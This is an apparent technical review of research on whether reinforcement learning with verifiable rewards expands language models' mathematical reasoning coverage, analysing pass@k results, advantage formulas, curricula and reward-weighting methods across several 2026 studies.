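The last 300 steps raised pass@1 on the competition problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. At 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen little or not at all. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, all six scored slightly higher than the original model at pass@256 on MATH500, and three did so on the competition problems. The loss seems to grow with longer training.

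Further tests supported the view that RLVR mostly reuses what the model can already do. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The original model also assigned high probability to the RLVR-trained model's answers, though this test covered only two problems. A model trained instead on a stronger model's worked solutions beat the original at every k, so pass@k can detect an improvement.

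Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR methods do not extend a model's reasoning capacity, but suggested that better exploration or longer training might change the result.

Their six algorithms process rewards differently, so the result looks stable across ways of handling the reward. But all six try to raise the average success rate, which is pass@1. Judging them by pass@256 creates a mismatch between the training objective and the task score, the first thing to check in any such claim. A small increase in p raises pass@k by that increase multiplied by

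k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this factor is about 198 when p is 1 in 1,000 and less than a trillionth when p is 1 in 8. Under pass@1 it is 1 in both cases. An algorithm that maximizes pass@1 can therefore work mostly on problems that already count as solved under pass@256.

### When every sampled answer is wrong

The strongest argument for a real limit concerns problems that the model almost never solves. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is most likely to happen on the problems a model would have to learn to solve in order to extend its abilities.

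With G independent answers, the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)ᴳ. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000:

- With 8 answers, it is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%.
- With 256 answers, it is 0.999²⁵⁶, or 77.4%.

If training visits the problem 20 times and samples 8 answers each time, there is still an 85% chance that none of them is correct. A bigger group is more likely to include a correct answer only because it has more samples. A group of 256 is no more likely to include one than 32 groups of 8, provided the success rate stays the same across the 32 groups.

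Better normalization can't fix this. Normalization subtracts one number from every reward in the group and divides the result by another. Equal rewards stay equal whatever those two numbers are, so if eight wrong answers all get the same reward, normalization can't distinguish the one that came closest.

The argument holds only if the checker gives no partial credit, all the answers come from the model itself, and the success rate stays low while the model trains on other problems. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because practice on easier problems may teach the model something that helps it solve a harder one.

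The argument also assumes that advantages are relative to the group. If each wrong answer instead gets a fixed reward of −1, a group of wrong answers does change the model. To see how much this can help, let g₊ be the average direction in which rewarding a correct answer pushes the model's weights, and g₋ the average direction for rewarding a wrong one. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, which implies that pg₊ + (1 − p)g₋ = 0. Penalizing a wrong answer therefore pushes the weights, on average, by

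−g₋ = [p/(1 − p)] g₊

This is the same direction as rewarding a correct answer, but at p = 0.001 the push is only about a thousandth as strong. If p is zero, the average push is also zero. Penalties can therefore help with problems the model solves very rarely, but unless they teach it something general, they can't lead it to a solution it would never produce.

### Changing only how the rewards count

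One way to test for a reward artifact is to train directly for pass@k, which uses the same problems and checker but gives more weight to problems with low success rates. Groups with no correct answer remain a difficulty, because they also get zero reward under pass@k.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, changed only the formula for the advantage. Rewards are 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the advantage is

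Â = (r − μ)/√(σ² + δ²) + (−1 if the answer is wrong)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ limits how large the first term can become. As in GRPO, a correct answer gets more credit when the rest of the group is mostly wrong. Unlike in GRPO, every wrong answer gets an extra penalty, so a group of eight wrong answers gives each one an advantage of −1 instead of 0. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains in pass@k across five mathematics benchmarks. They still accept that when the success rate approaches zero, RLVR struggles to find new solutions without outside help.

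Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested more directly which updates reduce pass@256. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, sampling eight answers per problem in each. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided much of the drop in pass@256.

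They then grouped problems by how many of the eight answers were correct and trained separate models, each on one group. Training only on problems with no correct answers raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers tended to lower it, with larger drops for easier groups. The experiment used a fixed penalty for wrong answers because group-relative advantages would all have been zero when every answer was wrong.

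This is good evidence that part of the loss at large k comes from how training effort is distributed across problems. It does not show that a model can learn from problems with a success rate of zero, because eight answers are too few to identify such problems. Chen and colleagues note that a model with a 90% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts still has a 93% chance of getting the first eight wrong.

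They also looked for new abilities during ordinary training. Of 976 problems from three benchmarks, the original model failed to solve 265 within 256 attempts each. After two passes through the training set, the model solved 70 of these at least once. Much of this gain could be luck. If all 265 problems had a fixed success rate of 1 in 1,000, 256 new attempts at each would solve about 60 of them without any learning.

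Repeated successes are better evidence. At that fixed rate, about 7 problems should have two or more correct answers, but Chen and colleagues found 27. Three of them had at least five. If a problem's success rate has not changed and it yields five correct answers across both tests, the chance that all five fall in the second test is about 3%. Some of the progress was therefore probably real, though a few such cases could arise by chance among so many problems. Sampling the original model another 256 times would show how many did.

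By the end of training, 38 of the 265 problems were still solved, but the model failed on 152 problems that the original model had solved. The original had produced at least five correct answers on 32 of those 152, so bad luck is unlikely to explain most of those 32 failures. New successes and larger losses can occur in the same run, and the overall pass@256 shows only the net change.

Chen and colleagues used these findings to design Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to problems with no correct answers among the eight and skips those with four or more. It also gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. These are the pass@256 scores, with a standard policy-gradient method called REINFORCE for comparison:

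| Benchmark | Original model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG also raised pass@1 above the original model's on all four benchmarks, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. It needed no new problems or outside solutions, so the loss of coverage under REINFORCE was largely a reward artifact, at least for this model and training set. The evidence that BBG extends coverage is weaker, because the coverage gains amount to about two problems on MATH-500, less than one on MinervaMath and three on AIME 2025, and each method was trained only once.

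### Adding worked solutions

Cai and colleagues took a different approach to problems that the model never solves. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem, with three random seeds, to find which problems the model could solve and in how many attempts. They picked 10 problems that it could barely solve and 10 just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to them. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did all this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

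The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts, but they failed 38 problems that the originals had solved.

This method changes more than how the reward is handled, because the teacher's solutions give the model information that the checker does not. The improvement is what we would expect if the argument about groups of wrong answers is right, since outside help can raise the success rate from zero to a level where RL has correct answers to reinforce. The main comparison also does not show how much the RL stage contributed, because it includes no model trained only on the teacher's solutions.

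The low starting scores are another reason for caution. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already been trained for long reasoning, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5%. The settings differed, but a result this low suggests that something besides reasoning, such as the answer format or a length limit, lowered the score. If so, training could raise pass@256 by fixing that problem without improving reasoning.

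Ordinary RLVR did not always lower pass@256 in this study. Without a teacher, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, slightly more than the curriculum did, and from 91.7% to 96.4% on MATH500.

### Reasoning or lucky guesses

Large-k pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a serious risk on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 23% of the problems at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. A model whose guesses vary more could therefore look more capable than one that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

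To test this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On the AIME, the original model had sound solutions to five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. They also removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without any reasoning, and the original model still solved more of the remaining problems at large k.

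The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the hand checks covered few problems. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Wen and others in which judging the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison between original and trained models.

Formatting can also distort the measure. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, and this raised the original model's scores on every benchmark. Under a stricter rule, part of the apparent gain from RLVR would have come from learning where to put the answer.

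Even a sound solution that appears once in 1,024 attempts may have little practical use unless something can identify it. If there is a reliable checker, as in programming, pass@k measures what a user could get by running more attempts. Otherwise, pass@1 or the accuracy of the most common answer is usually more relevant.

### Can reweighting old strategies extend coverage?

Cheng and colleagues offer a proof that allows both outcomes. They treat answering as choosing a strategy from a fixed set and then carrying it out. Training on some problems changes how often the model picks each strategy on others, without adding new strategies. Suppose that only one strategy works on a certain problem and the original model picks it once in 1,000 attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 23%. If training raises that share to 2%, pass@256 rises to 99%. If training reduces it to zero, the model can no longer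 solve the problem.

The proof assumes that a solution succeeds whenever the model picks a valid strategy. It also fixes the set of strategies from the start, so it can't show whether RLVR ever creates new ones. It does show that pass@k can rise without a new strategy, and can fall even when training has taught the model something.

Their experiments produced both outcomes. Pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen3 model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 by 17 points to 51%. On a set of programming problems, pass@1024 moved in opposite directions after training on mathematics alone and after training on mathematics and code. A general ceiling on coverage set by the original model would not fit these results, at least at 1,024 attempts.

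Cheng and colleagues also compared the two models on 240 questions, with each model answering every question 16 times. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new to the model, since a strategy that the original used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

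Longer training may also matter. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink over 450 steps. The number of steps alone can't explain the difference, because the two projects used different tasks and ProRL included measures to keep its model's answers varied.

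Frontier systems in 2026 have gone far beyond earlier models in mathematics, but this does not settle the dispute, because those systems combine pretraining, several kinds of further training, and often tools and many attempts at each problem. To isolate RLVR's contribution, researchers would have to take one of these models just before its RLVR stage, give it the same tools and number of attempts, and see which problems it still could not solve.
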